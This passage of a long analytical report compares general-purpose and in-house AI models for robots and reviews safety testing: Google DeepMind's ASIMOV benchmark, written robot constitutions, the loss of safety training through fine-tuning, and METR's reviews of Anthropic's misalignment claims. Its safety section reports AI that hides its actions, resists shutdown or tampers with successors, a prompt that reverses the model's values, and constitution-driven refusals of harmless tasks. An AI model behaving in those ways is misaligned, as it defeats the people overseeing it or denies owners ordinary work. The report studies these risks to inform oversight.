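Money may have influenced the decision too. OpenAI reportedly lost $10.9 billion from operations in its latest quarter, and it is preparing for a possible stock market listing. But it had been spending heavily on robots until shortly before the decision. According to 凤凰网's *刚开出330万元年薪抢人，OpenAI突然撤销机器人团队，行业要变天了！* (2026), a Chinese news report, about 100 people were collecting robot data in shifts at a San Francisco laboratory early in the year, and OpenAI was planning a second one. 钟's *OpenAI组织调整，解散机器人团队* (2026) quotes an OpenAI engineer who said after the change that robotics research was continuing and 15 related jobs were open. OpenAI had more than 800 vacancies in total.

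The reorganisation is good evidence of what OpenAI's researchers believe, but weaker evidence that they are right. OpenAI closed a robotics team in 2020 and rebuilt one four years later.

### What Astra can do with a robot

NVIDIA tested Astra in October on RoboLab-120, a set of simulated object-handling tasks. 宋 (2026) reports in *OpenAI撤销机器人团队* that Astra succeeded 74.8 percent of the time when it worked through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and 66.3 percent when it generated the movements directly. Specialised robot models succeeded 51 percent of the time.

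*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) describes a broader test on 12 benchmarks and eight real robots. Before most of the simulated tasks, Astra used recorded demonstrations to write a package of instructions, reference movements and short programs for its own use. Its weights did not change. On four tasks from a humanoid benchmark called SIMPLE, the package raised its success rate from 70.8 to 90.8 percent.

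These packages could also reduce the risk of hold-up. If fitting a model to a robot produces readable notes and code, the robot maker can keep them and perhaps give them to another supplier's model. The packages were not tested with a different model, though, and they helped less on tasks unlike the demonstrations.

Astra controlled all eight real robots, from single arms to a Unitree G1 humanoid, with no demonstrations and no robot-specific training. It picked up and placed rigid objects in 17 of 18 trials. When a two-armed robot was putting a flower into a vase and the camera on the arm inserting the flower could not see the opening, Astra moved the other arm to get a better view, a behavior that models trained on human demonstrations rarely learn.

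*Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) tested Astra as the controller of a simulated humanoid's whole body. Astra passed the benchmark's thresholds for standing, walking and crawling, but did badly at most tasks that need hands, scoring 6 on a cube-handling task with a threshold of 370. These results could suggest that a general-purpose model can replace an in-house one more easily for balance than for hand control, but simulators usually pause while a model computes, and a real humanoid may fall over while it waits for its next command.

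### HomeBody

*HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a system from Stanford and Caltech, does not use a vision-language-action model (VLA). It connects Astra to a G1 and gives Astra five skills to call: walking to a place, picking up an object, putting it down, opening a drawer and taking something out of a drawer. Astra chooses each skill and its target, then receives the result, so it can change the plan if a step fails.

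The robot first explored an unfamiliar kitchen, recording video, depth images and laser scans. Astra used the recordings to build a three-dimensional simulation of the room, which helped it keep track of objects out of view. In the first task, the robot gathered coffee bags on the kitchen island and threw away spoiled milk and juice cartons. In the second, someone asked for their medicine without saying where it was. The robot found the right drawer from its stored images, handed over the medicine and threw out a carton. Huh and colleagues had not collected training data in that kitchen or trained a new movement policy for the tasks.

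Videos of completed tasks can't show how often the robot fails. Individual skills sometimes need a second attempt, as in the published clip of the robot opening a drawer. The robot is also slow. One clip of it reaching into a drawer is sped up as much as 14 times, and 智东西's *加州理工学院联合斯坦福推具身系统，让GPT-6 Astra帮人干活了* (2026) notes that the task videos are heavily sped up too. The same report adds that the robot never rummages through clutter, which is a large part of tidying a real kitchen.

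If this approach works more widely, it threatens specialist suppliers as much as in-house teams, because Physical Intelligence sells the kind of model, a VLA, that HomeBody leaves out. But someone still has to build the skills and the balance controller underneath them. Five skills are manageable, but a useful household robot might need hundreds. Figure argues that switching between separate controllers for walking and grasping is slow and brittle, because lifting an object changes the robot's balance and taking a step changes what it can reach. HomeBody is slow, which fits that criticism, although some of the delay may come from Astra's thinking time.

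### Thinking time, cost and touch

Reaction time is the most serious obstacle to running a robot with a model like Astra. In the eight-robot study, the G1 spent about 90 percent of each run waiting for Astra's output, and a single attempt to pick something up took more than an hour. On RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark, a standard attempt allows between 8 and 76 seconds of movement, while Astra's computation took 55 minutes on average, at least 43 times as long.

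The delay can also make a correct decision useless. In a simulated kitchen where time kept running, Astra watched an egg cook and decided to turn off the burner once the egg had set. The decision took 8 seconds, but the robot didn't turn the burner off until about 90 seconds after the egg set, and by then the egg had charred. In another run, Astra left a refrigerator open for almost eight minutes while it dealt with some fruit.

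Astra costs little per hour, but the robot spends most of that hour standing still, waiting for the model. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* gives a rule of thumb of about $1 per million tokens (the units of text and images that a model processes). At that price, Astra costs roughly $1 an hour on one simulated benchmark and $5 an hour on another. On RoboDojo, it used about 2.6 million tokens per attempt. A faster model that did the same amount of thinking without making the robot wait would cost at least $120 per hour of work at the same token price.

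A robot working 2,000 hours a year would then incur usage fees of $240,000. In the toy model from the section on economic theory, replacing the $2,000 licence fee with that sum raises the saving from an in-house model from $2,500 to $240,500 per robot. If building the model still costs $100 million a year, the break-even point falls from 40,000 robots a year to about 416. This assumes that an in-house model could do the work nearly as well, which is the point in dispute. The price of AI work could also fall a long way. Still, when a supplier charges for use, the customers who use its model most have the strongest reason to replace it.

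Fine manipulation is another weakness. Astra failed in all 11 attempts to insert a plug, on three robots, and folded a cloth in two of four attempts on one arm. With a pair of many-jointed hands, it failed to grasp anything in three attempts, then succeeded in all three attempts after a person wrote grasping programs for it. More attempts are not always possible on real machines, as some trials ended when a motor overheated or a collision triggered a protective stop.

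Connectivity is a limited problem for general-purpose models because it affects only the layers that run off the robot. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI bets general models can replace robot brains*, argues that delays and lost connections are unacceptable in factories, but accepts that planning may belong in the cloud. *ATLAS* (2026) describes a system divided this way, in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 acts as the slow planner through a separate computer, while the software that moves the G1's body runs on the robot. If the connection dropped, the robot would lose its planner but should be able to stay upright.

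O'Shei also cites Russ Tedrake of MIT, who says robotics companies working in factories gather physical data about each site that general datasets cannot reproduce. A robot maker can keep this data private and train its own model on it. But it could also use the data as demonstrations for a rented model, so a company that owns such data doesn't necessarily have to build its own model.

### Combining a general model with a robot model

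A robot maker can combine a general model with its own. In the RoboDojo experiments, researchers paired Astra with π0.5, a later version of Physical Intelligence's VLA that they had fine-tuned for the benchmark.

| Arrangement | Success rate | Astra tokens per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 6.9% | None |
| Astra sets sub-goals and π0.5 carries them out unchecked | 5.8% | 0.4 million |
| Astra alone | 15.6% | 2.6 million |
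| π0.5 proposes movements and Astra checks four at a time | 25.8% | 2.8 million |
| Astra alone, with notes from demonstrations | 29.7% | 9.6 million |
| Astra checks π0.5's movements, with notes from demonstrations | 54.2% | 19.3 million |

The best arrangement combined a general model with a movement model, so a better general model can make a robot maker's own movement model more valuable instead of replacing it. The combination cost about $19 an attempt and failed almost half the time.

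In the second row, the planner only passes on instructions, and this setup did slightly worse than π0.5 alone. That counts against the simplest division of labour, in which the planner is easy to replace. Astra helped when it could reject or correct each proposed movement of the robot's hand. Hand positions are still a simple enough format for different suppliers to use, but this approach requires a much more closely involved planner.

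### Google's robot model in car factories

Google DeepMind has kept a specialised robot model, and so far it has better evidence from workplaces than OpenAI does. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) describes the version released on 10 November as the lab's most capable VLA. Only Google's robotics partners can use it.

凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) reports tests on more than 200 real tasks, including tying a bow on a gift box and transferring liquids with a pipette. The success rate was 30 to 100 percent higher than the earlier baseline, depending on the task, and the robots worked 20 to 30 percent faster. The improvements are hard to interpret without the starting rates, because a 100 percent gain could mean going from 10 to 20 percent or from 45 to 90.

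The factory trial took place on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoid moved metal brackets from bulk bins into containers in the order the line needed them. Gemini Robotics ER kept track of the job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands. Google DeepMind reports a 96 percent success rate but has not disclosed how many attempts the robot made, how long they took or whether it kept up with the line. If the figure counts individual brackets, the robot got one in 25 wrong, which could mean many errors in a shift.

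Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said that a few weeks of further training had improved the model considerably and that performance dropped only slightly on the real line, 宋 reported in the financial newspaper 科创板日报. Cardenas has an interest in the partnership's success, but a few weeks is much less time than it takes to build a model.

The trial supports buying from a frontier lab, but it gives little support to the idea that a single general model is enough, since Google used one model to follow the job and another to move the robot. Google is also building more of the layers that robot makers usually build themselves. In *Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 controls whole humanoids*, Constantin (2026) reported in July that the previous version could control a humanoid's entire body, though its dexterity lagged. Balance software may therefore become something robot makers can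 buy.

### Model developers that move into robots

OpenAI is developing its own humanoid, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, hopes to demonstrate it in 2027. Parvez (2026) reports in *OpenAI is building a humanoid robot* that Altman considers the robot's "brain" harder to create than its body. If he's right, a frontier lab that enters robotics has already begun work on the harder part.

A frontier lab such as OpenAI could also integrate vertically by making its own robots. That would count towards the prediction that robot makers build their own models, but the model would still be subject to the lab's safety checks unless OpenAI exempted its robots.

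An OpenAI humanoid could bring one fleet under a frontier lab's checks but encourage several other robot makers to leave OpenAI. In Besanson's model, customers have reason to distrust a supplier that competes with them, and Figure left OpenAI when OpenAI was only beginning to return to robotics.

Amazon is a different kind of integrated firm because it uses large numbers of robots in its own warehouses, so it has a use for its own model before it sells anything. HumanoidMegaHub, an industry news site, reported on 5 December that Amazon had built a 62-billion-parameter robot model and was already running it on 500 robots.

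Chinese language-model developers are also hiring for robotics. *Giving AI models bodies* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, describes a DeepSeek research job that covers robot data, model training and robot control. MiniMax wants an engineer to help its models understand space, break a goal into steps and adjust the plan as conditions change, which is roughly what the planning layer does. Moonshot AI has a small team that recruits mostly through personal referrals and prefers people who have worked with real robots.

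DeepSeek has invested in robotics companies as well as advertising jobs. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek、Kimi同时出手，国产AI下一个大动作来了* (2026), drawing on the Financial Times, reports that it joined the first funding round of Grid Robotics, in addition to its stake in Unitree. But none of the three labs has a robot model in wide use. Wang Peng of the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences told Global Times that labs used to collecting cheap text from the internet have not adapted to the cost of robot data, which takes equipment, time and labour for every attempted grasp.

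DeepSeek and Moonshot have published the weights of major language models. If they do the same with robot models, Chinese robot makers will have less reason to pretrain their own. But neither lab could monitor or recall the downloaded copies, so a robot can run an adapted version of a lab's model without being under that lab's oversight.

### A forecast by layer and type of firm

Most robot makers will probably buy or adapt the model that plans jobs and interprets language, because frontier labs can spread its cost over customers in every industry. They will probably build their own software for controlling balance and motors, because it is cheap to train, must react in milliseconds and depends on the robot's body. Whether they buy or build the model for arm and hand movement will probably depend on the size of the firm. The table gives a forecast for the end of 2028.

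| Type of firm | Planning and language | Arms and hands | Balance and motor control | What would refute the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large-volume humanoid maker | Builds a model for routine requests; buys or adapts one for long or unfamiliar jobs | Builds | Builds | Firms selling over 10,000 robots a year mostly rent their arm control, or match rivals on long jobs without any outside model |
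| Small robot maker | Buys | Buys or adapts | Builds, or uses the hardware supplier's | Many firms selling under 1,000 robots a year pretrain their own main model |
| Industrial arm maker | Buys | Buys or adapts | Builds | Several of the largest makers ship a VLA they pretrained themselves as the standard option |
| Chinese maker using open weights | Adapts | Adapts, with growing in-house work | Builds | Most of its new robots run on a rented closed model, or on one it trained from random weights |

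The forecast is least certain for large-volume humanoid makers. They have enough robots to justify training a movement model and the most to fear from a supplier that competes with them. Figure shows no sign of giving up its own models. 宋 reports that Figure has arranged with Nscale, a data-centre company, to train robot models on up to 100,000 graphics processors. But the RoboDojo results suggest that even a firm with a good movement model would gain from adding a general one. Tesla's use of Grok for speech on an Optimus prototype is an early example of that combination.

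Boston Dynamics may show whether a large manufacturer will favor general-purpose or in-house models. It relies on Google DeepMind for part of its software, but in October it appointed Rohit Prasad as chief executive. *Amid Its Big Humanoid Robot Rollout* (Pearl, 2026) notes that Prasad led the development of in-house AI models at Amazon. His background only hints at what the company will do, and a decision to replace Gemini Robotics with its own model would be much better evidence.

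Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tests how well frontier language models control a simulated G1 humanoid on ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practises a task five times, keeps only its notes and code, and then attempts ten new scenes. If robot makers entered their own models in a test like this, outsiders could compare them fairly with general models and judge whether building in-house improves performance or only makes a firm less dependent on outside suppliers.

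Small robot makers can't spread the cost of pretraining over enough machines, and adapting someone else's model is getting easier. AIAIAI.FYI's news digest *Robotics & physical AI* reports that Multiverse Computing shrank the π0.5 model by 60 percent to run on a small robot computer with 8 gigabytes of memory, where the original ran out of memory. Multiverse also says the smaller model scored higher on three public benchmarks, including 30.8 percent against 20.5 percent on one of them.

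Industrial arm makers already have precise motor control, and an arm bolted to the floor does not need to balance. They lack a model that can cope with parts lying in unexpected positions, and Google is testing one at Mercedes. A factory can also provide a reliable network connection and an engineer to supervise. The main reason for an arm maker to build its own model would be a customer that refused to share images of its production line with any outside supplier, although licensed weights might satisfy that customer too.

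Chinese humanoid makers can download strong models for free and modify them without needing permission, so they have little reason to pretrain a language layer. Unitree's plan to spend 2.02 billion yuan on its own models is the best evidence against this forecast. Its founder, Wang Xingxing, has also praised GPT-6, a closed American model. According to 凤凰网, he said in October that it had brought a breakthrough in planning and navigation for robots.

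The Chinese forecast matters most for oversight because it involves the most robots. A Beijing research firm counted 49,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in the first three quarters of 2026, 95 percent of them from Chinese manufacturers, according to Global Times. Counterpoint Research counted just over 38,000, according to HumanoidMegaHub, so the total is uncertain. If the 95 percent figure is roughly right and most Chinese makers adapt open weights, most of the world's humanoids will run planning models from outside developers that cannot monitor their use.

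## Safety evaluations at frontier labs and at robot makers

If most humanoids run models that no frontier lab supervises, how much safety is lost depends on what the labs' tests would have caught. The labs designed those tests mainly for models that answer questions, write code and do research on a computer. Google DeepMind has also tested whether its models recognise danger around a robot. Robot makers have published little about how they test their own models.

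### What "capable" means for a robot model

The network that moves the body in Figure's Helix outputs only target positions for the joints. It therefore has none of the abilities that most worry frontier labs, such as planning a major cyberattack or explaining how to make a nerve agent.

The VLM above that network may contain more knowledge. In the first Helix, it could have retained some knowledge of chemicals or weapons from its original training on internet data. An ordinary user couldn't get at this knowledge, because the VLM outputs numbers instead of text. A thief with the weights might recover it, but downloading the original open-weight model would be easier. Figure built more of Helix 2.5 itself and pretrained it only on recordings of human behaviour, so it presumably contains even less knowledge of weapons and is less dangerous in this respect.

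An assessment of a robot model has to separate at least four kinds of harm, because they depend on different abilities.

| Kind of harm | Example | Layer most involved | What makes it possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic misuse | The model explains how to grow a dangerous pathogen | Planning and language | Expert knowledge |
| Semantic safety failure | The robot puts a soft toy on a hot stove | Planning and language | Too little common sense about the scene |
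| Physical injury | An arm swings into a bystander's head | Movement, balance and hardware | Strength and speed |
| Loss of human control | The model hides what it is doing or resists being switched off | Planning and language | Long-range planning and deception |

These categories overlap, since a robot that hands a knife to a toddler has failed at semantic safety and may also cause an injury. But technical progress affects them differently. A more knowledgeable model is more useful to someone who wants to build a weapon, and a better planner would be harder to keep under control. Progress mostly improves semantic safety, because a model that recognises bleach is less likely to pour it into soup. A rule that applied only to the most capable models would not cover the robots most likely to make that mistake.

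A robot that does careful laboratory work could contribute to catastrophic misuse even if the user gets the instructions elsewhere. Gemini Robotics 2.5 can transfer liquids with a pipette, an ability that a written biology test would not measure. For now, though, general-purpose robots are much less reliable than a trained technician.

In-house models are therefore capable enough to need oversight for semantic safety and injury. The case that they are capable enough to need it for catastrophic misuse is weak as long as robot makers train modest models for housework and factory jobs. It would become stronger if a robot maker trained its own general-purpose planner, which would need wide knowledge to handle unfamiliar requests.

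### What frontier labs test for

A safety framework is a lab's published set of rules on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. OpenAI wrote it to prevent harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, covers similar risks and adds harmful manipulation. One robot injuring one person falls far below the scale of harm OpenAI describes. A bad software update sent to a million robots might reach it, but neither lab listed that as a risk it tracks.

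Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses the models the company had already built. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the report's 186 pages cover three main threats: misaligned models in high-stakes settings, AI that automates research and development, and the production of chemical and biological weapons. A misaligned model pursues goals its developer did not intend.

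Anthropic's argument about misalignment mostly concerns models it uses internally. The part on safeguards against a catastrophe has about eight pages on these models and about one on models customers use, where Anthropic considers a catastrophe less likely. A robot maker that pays to use Claude is a customer, so its robots come under the shorter discussion. This emphasis is reasonable for the threats Anthropic has in mind, because a model with access to a lab's training code might tamper with its successors, while a model that plans a robot's cleaning round has little opportunity to do so.

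Labs report many of their test results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. The tests are mostly written questions and computer tasks, and outside evaluators use similar ones. METR (2026), a non-profit research group, tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before Anthropic released the model. Mythos 5 did well enough that METR would need to write harder tasks to put an upper limit on the model's abilities. Software tasks like these don't test whether the model would notice a child behind a robot.

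Few if any frontier labs other than Google appear to have tested how their models behave in a robot before release. Anthropic came close in November 2025 with Project Fetch, in which two teams of its employees, none of them roboticists, tried to operate a four-legged robot. The team that could use Claude finished more tasks and worked faster. The experiment measured how much Claude helps people use robots, not whether it would refuse to do something dangerous with one.

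Independent researchers put GPT-6 Astra in real robots only after OpenAI released it, and they mainly counted completed tasks. In the HomeBody experiment described earlier, Astra found a person's medicine and had the robot hand it over. A safety test would also check what Astra does when a young child asks for medicine.

Anthropic appears to have acted on its test results for biological weapons. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an October reply in which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company has very strong biological safeguards because its own trials gave concerning results. Amodei was answering Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate who had objected that the third version of Anthropic's safety framework abandons a commitment to slow down or stop, whatever competitors do, if the company can't give enough assurance about the risks. According to Mowshowitz,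 Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

A robot maker that pays to use Claude therefore gets real protection against one kind of misuse, though Anthropic can change the terms. This protection matters little in a laundry robot, since anyone who wants help with a pathogen can more easily ask a chatbot, but it would matter more in a laboratory robot.

### How Google DeepMind tests a robot's judgement

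Google DeepMind's main test of semantic safety is the ASIMOV benchmark. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues built it because staging thousands of accidents with real robots would be unsafe (*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, 2025). Most questions describe or show a situation, add an instruction, and ask whether the instruction is undesirable.

The injury questions are based on records from about 100 American hospitals with emergency departments, which together report around 500,000 injuries a year. In one entry, a 56-year-old woman cut her finger while cleaning kitchen tongs. The researchers gave Gemini 1.5 Pro the 338,265 cases from 2023. For each case, it generated a scene from the point of view of the injured person, or of someone nearby such as a parent, and actions that would make the injury more or less likely. In one question, a 68-year-old woman can't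 reach a closet shelf and is about to fetch a chair. The model being tested has to judge the instruction to stand on the very edge of the chair.

To make some questions harder, the researchers had a language model add a fact that should reverse the right answer. For example, mowing across a steep slope may be unsafe with one lawnmower but acceptable with another. As a result, more of the questions cover cases where a simple rule of thumb fails.

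The image questions start from harmless pictures of homes and offices, filmed by robots and by people wearing head cameras. Gemini proposed a dangerous addition to each picture, such as a small child beside the robot or a chainsaw on the table, and an image generator drew it in. Gemini then wrote several situations for the new picture, since picking up the chainsaw, for example, might be right for a demolition robot but wrong for a robot butler.

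Sermanet and colleagues noticed that a model could often answer these questions without using the picture, so they collected 59 more images by hand and wrote instructions for them such as "Place finger under this", where the answer depends on what "this" is. Another set of questions poses ethical dilemmas, many drawn from science fiction.

The collection contains about 2.9 million instructions, but nearly all are for training models or generating rules. The validation set has 2,273, and people supplied 1,140 labels for it. On the 163 injury instructions that people had labelled, Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with them 89.7 percent of the time and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo 90.6 percent. With so few instructions, the margin of error is about five percentage points either way, so the two models effectively tied.

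That tie matters when a robot maker decides whether to build or buy a model. GPT-4 Turbo judged household dangers as well as Google's model did, even though it was a general-purpose model that OpenAI had not designed for robots. Much of the knowledge a robot needs about dangers such as bleach and stoves evidently comes from broad training on text and images. A robot maker that adapts a good open-weight VLM starts with that knowledge, but one that pretrains its model only on recordings of chores has to teach it some other way, because those recordings rarely show the harm such dangers cause.

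#### Written rules for robots

Sermanet and colleagues also tested whether a model's judgement improves when it reads a set of written rules, which they call a constitution, before answering each question. Gemini generated each constitution by writing a rule to prevent each imagined accident, then merging the rules and removing duplicates. In some versions, it also searched for a case in which a rule gave the wrong answer and amended the rule to cover it.

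They ran the model twice with each constitution. In the second run, they told it to treat good as bad and bad as good while still obeying the constitution, to imitate a model whose own values have become unreliable. The table shows Gemini 1.5 Pro's agreement with people across the whole benchmark.

| Rules given to the model | Length in characters | Normal run | Values reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
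| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| 128 rules generated from science fiction | 17,413 | 83.9% | 79.6% |
| 128 rules generated from images, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% |

Rules made little difference to a model with sound judgement but a large difference to one without it. The comparison slightly favors the constitutions, because the researchers had to ask the model a vaguer question when it had no rules to check. They also compared 339 constitutions and reported the best, so some of its lead is probably luck. That constitution is about as long as a short novel, and a robot that consulted it before every action would respond slowly.

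Rules also produced some odd refusals. In a live video demonstration, the model objected to cutting a banana because its constitution protected fragile items. Sermanet and colleagues did not intend these constitutions for robots that need safety guarantees.

Ninety percent agreement can still mean many errors across a fleet. In a hypothetical fleet of 10,000 robots, each robot receives 100 instructions a day, and one instruction in 1,000 is dangerous. A model that judged 90 percent of both dangerous and harmless instructions correctly would let through 100 dangerous ones a day. It would also refuse almost 100,000 harmless ones, or about ten per robot, and the owners might well turn the check off. Everyday requests are mostly easier than ASIMOV's questions, so a real robot should do better. Even so, a single accuracy figure is of little use for judging a robot's safety without separate rates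 for missed dangers and false alarms.

A second limit is that the questions in this version of ASIMOV alert the model to the danger. A robot clearing a table has to notice the hazard itself while doing something else. Google DeepMind's later versions come closer to testing this. ASIMOV-2.0, released in September 2025, includes generated videos of scenes that turn from safe to unsafe, and questions about physical limits such as the weight a robot can lift. ASIMOV-Agentic followed in 2026 with Gemini Robotics ER 2.

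Google DeepMind published the ASIMOV data, so a robot maker can run the test on a model it built itself. It can also copy the separate "safety brain", a second model that checks each command before the robot carries it out. In a small trial, Sermanet and colleagues gave such a checker seven dangerous driving commands, and several versions of it caught all seven. Every command was dangerous, so a checker that rejected everything would have scored just as well. A robot maker that leaves Google therefore still has access to the test and the design, but it loses a supplier that has already done the work and has to decide for itself whether to repeat it.

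### Whether safety training survives adaptation

Google DeepMind developed the first Gemini Robotics models from Gemini 2.0, so they started with Gemini's safety training. Most of that training concerns conversation, such as avoiding hate speech, improper medical advice and leaks of personal information. This is useful in a robot that talks, but it has little to do with physical safety, such as where the robot puts a knife.

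Google DeepMind's robot models needed extra training for new kinds of output. Gemini Robotics-ER, which interprets scenes, can point to things in a picture, and a user might ask it to pick out a person based on a stereotype. The model rejected 20 percent of such requests before the extra training and 96 percent afterwards. The original safety training had not carried over well to pointing, but Google DeepMind could largely fix the problem once it had looked for it.

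Google DeepMind also trained Gemini Robotics-ER on ASIMOV questions. The model then scored about the same on the benchmark as the ordinary Gemini 2.0 Flash, so adapting Gemini to robotics had not made it worse at judging dangers described in text or shown in images, at least after this additional safety training. The training also made the model harder to mislead with a prompt that reversed good and bad.

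Those scores are for a model that answers in text. A VLA produces movements, and a question-and-answer test can't establish whether it would carry out a harmful request. There is reason to expect a VLA to be somewhat worse at refusing. A chatbot learns to refuse from examples of refusals, whereas recordings of robots at work almost always show a robot doing what someone asked. In the first Helix's training data, a VLM wrote the commands to fit the recorded movements, so the robot had, in effect, obeyed every command. Training on such data gives a model no obvious way to learn when not to act.

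Experiments on language models also suggest that adapting a model can weaken its safety training. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that retraining GPT-3.5 Turbo on an ordinary, harmless set of instructions raised the share of harmful requests it answered from under 6 percent to over 30 percent. Training a VLM on robot movements changes the model much more, but the cases differ because Qi's experiment measured harmful text, and a VLA may lose the ability to write coherent text at all. A better test would give a VLM the same dangerous requests before and after robot training, and check for harmful movements as well as harmful text.

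Deliberate attacks can also defeat the safeguards of AI-controlled robots, as Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) document in *Safety in Embodied AI*, a survey of more than 500 papers.

The difference between rented and in-house models shrinks when the robot maker adapts the rented one. Fitting a licensed copy of Google's on-device model to a new arm changes the weights, just as adapting an open-weight VLM does, so Google's test results may no longer hold. The original safety training is most likely to survive when a robot calls an unchanged model for its plans, as HomeBody does with Astra. Even then, the model receives only what the robot's software sends it. If the model's plan calls for a cup and the movement policy picks up one full of boiling water, the model's safety training may not help.

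### What robot makers publish about safety

Robot makers have no established equivalent of the system card. Figure's announcements are unusually detailed about network size, training data and success rates, but they are product announcements. For the Helix 2.5 trials, it would help to know how many of the 183 failures were safety interventions, and what the robot was about to do before each intervention.

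In January 2025, Figure announced a Center for the Advancement of Humanoid Safety under Robert Gruendel, its head of product safety, and promised regular updates on its testing. Gruendel left Figure later that year and is now suing it. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026), a profile of Adcock, notes that Figure has published few deployment numbers and that nobody has independently tested its home demonstrations.

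The lack of outside testing will matter more once the robots leave supervised trials. In November 2026, Adcock said he hoped a Figure robot could do several hours of chores in any home within six months, though he did not promise it. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., he also said Figure would sell to consumers only after proving the robots safe and reliable. He has not said what evidence would be enough, or who outside Figure would check it.

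Some robot makers can cite a supplier's safety tests. Apptronik and Boston Dynamics use Google's robot models, so Google has at least tested the part of their software that interprets scenes. Unitree and UBTech have adapted language and vision models from Alibaba and DeepSeek, which tested them, if at all, as general-purpose models and not as parts of a humanoid.

Robot makers may have innocent reasons for not publishing safety test results. They may share them with a factory customer, an insurer or a certification body under a confidentiality agreement. Much of their safety work concerns certified stops and force limits, which engineers document in technical files instead of research papers. A serious accident could ruin a young company, so it has a strong reason to test. But a family leasing a home robot lacks the bargaining power of a car factory, which can refuse to buy until it has seen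 the results.

### The lawsuit by Figure's former head of product safety

The best-known allegation about safety inside a humanoid maker comes from Gruendel, a former Figure employee who sued the company on 21 November 2025 in the federal court for the Northern District of California. As Bloomberg Law reported in *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025), he claims that Figure fired him days after he raised safety concerns with its executives. He also claims that it had dismissed several of his earlier warnings and proposals because it wanted to bring a humanoid to market quickly.

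Gruendel says he warned executives, including Adcock, that the robots were "powerful enough to fracture a human skull". He also alleges that a malfunctioning robot cut into a steel refrigerator door and that Figure "gutted" a safety plan it had shown to investors, according to CNBC's reporting on the complaint, as relayed by Ngo (2025) in *Engineer says he was fired*. He is seeking damages.

Figure denies the allegations. A spokesperson said the company had dismissed Gruendel for "poor performance" and would discredit his claims in court. By early December 2026, none of the claims had gone to trial, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.

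Gruendel's complaint gives only his side, and a dismissed employee has an interest in presenting the dismissal as retaliation. But he was well placed to know about Figure's safety work, and some of his claims should be easy to check. Documents should show whether Figure changed the plan after showing it to investors, and the force of a robot's arm can be measured. A dangerous result wouldn't settle the case, because many industrial robots could fracture a skull, and factories manage the risk by keeping people away from them or by limiting speed and force. The important question is whether Figure had adequate safeguards for robots that would work near people.

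The case is relevant to only part of the argument about in-house models. If Gruendel is right, Figure overrode its own safety staff, and employees may be a weak substitute for an outside check. But OpenAI's safety evaluations would not have measured how hard Figure's robot could hit someone, so Figure would have had the same problem if it had kept OpenAI as its supplier. OpenAI might have heard about the concerns and objected, as Mobileye says it did with Tesla, but Mobileye had little success.

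### How strong the labs' own evaluations are

The argument about in-house models depends on frontier labs' checks working. METR has examined Anthropic's claims about its models several times in 2026 and found serious gaps, even for the threats Anthropic takes most seriously.

Writing for METR in October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models low. They attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and much less to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They considered the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and weren't sure that Anthropic's methods would detect a rise in risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version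 made its monitoring look weaker than the published evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions during that process.

METR reached similar conclusions about AI that automates research. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February 2026 report, argues that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low. By November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed the threshold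 Anthropic had set as an early warning.

These findings make the safety loss from building models in-house look smaller. If Anthropic's models are safe mainly because they can't yet do enough damage, a robot maker's narrower model should pose even less risk from the same threats, with or without Anthropic's checks. This argument depends on robot models staying narrow, and it doesn't apply to semantic safety or physical injury, where a model can do harm because it isn't capable enough.

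METR questioned how confidently Anthropic could rule out rare and catastrophic behaviour, which is much harder than showing that a model usually refuses to help with a weapon. A robot maker that rents a planner still benefits from the labs' easier tests, even if the harder ones are inconclusive.

Anthropic's evaluations are also open to correction in a way that Figure's are not. METR could find the gaps because Anthropic had set out its reasoning and let outsiders read it. Google, Meta and OpenAI have also allowed some scrutiny, joining Anthropic in a pilot assessment of the AI agents they use internally for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR's access to Anthropic grew during the year, and for its November work it saw extensive non-public data and the private version of the risk report.

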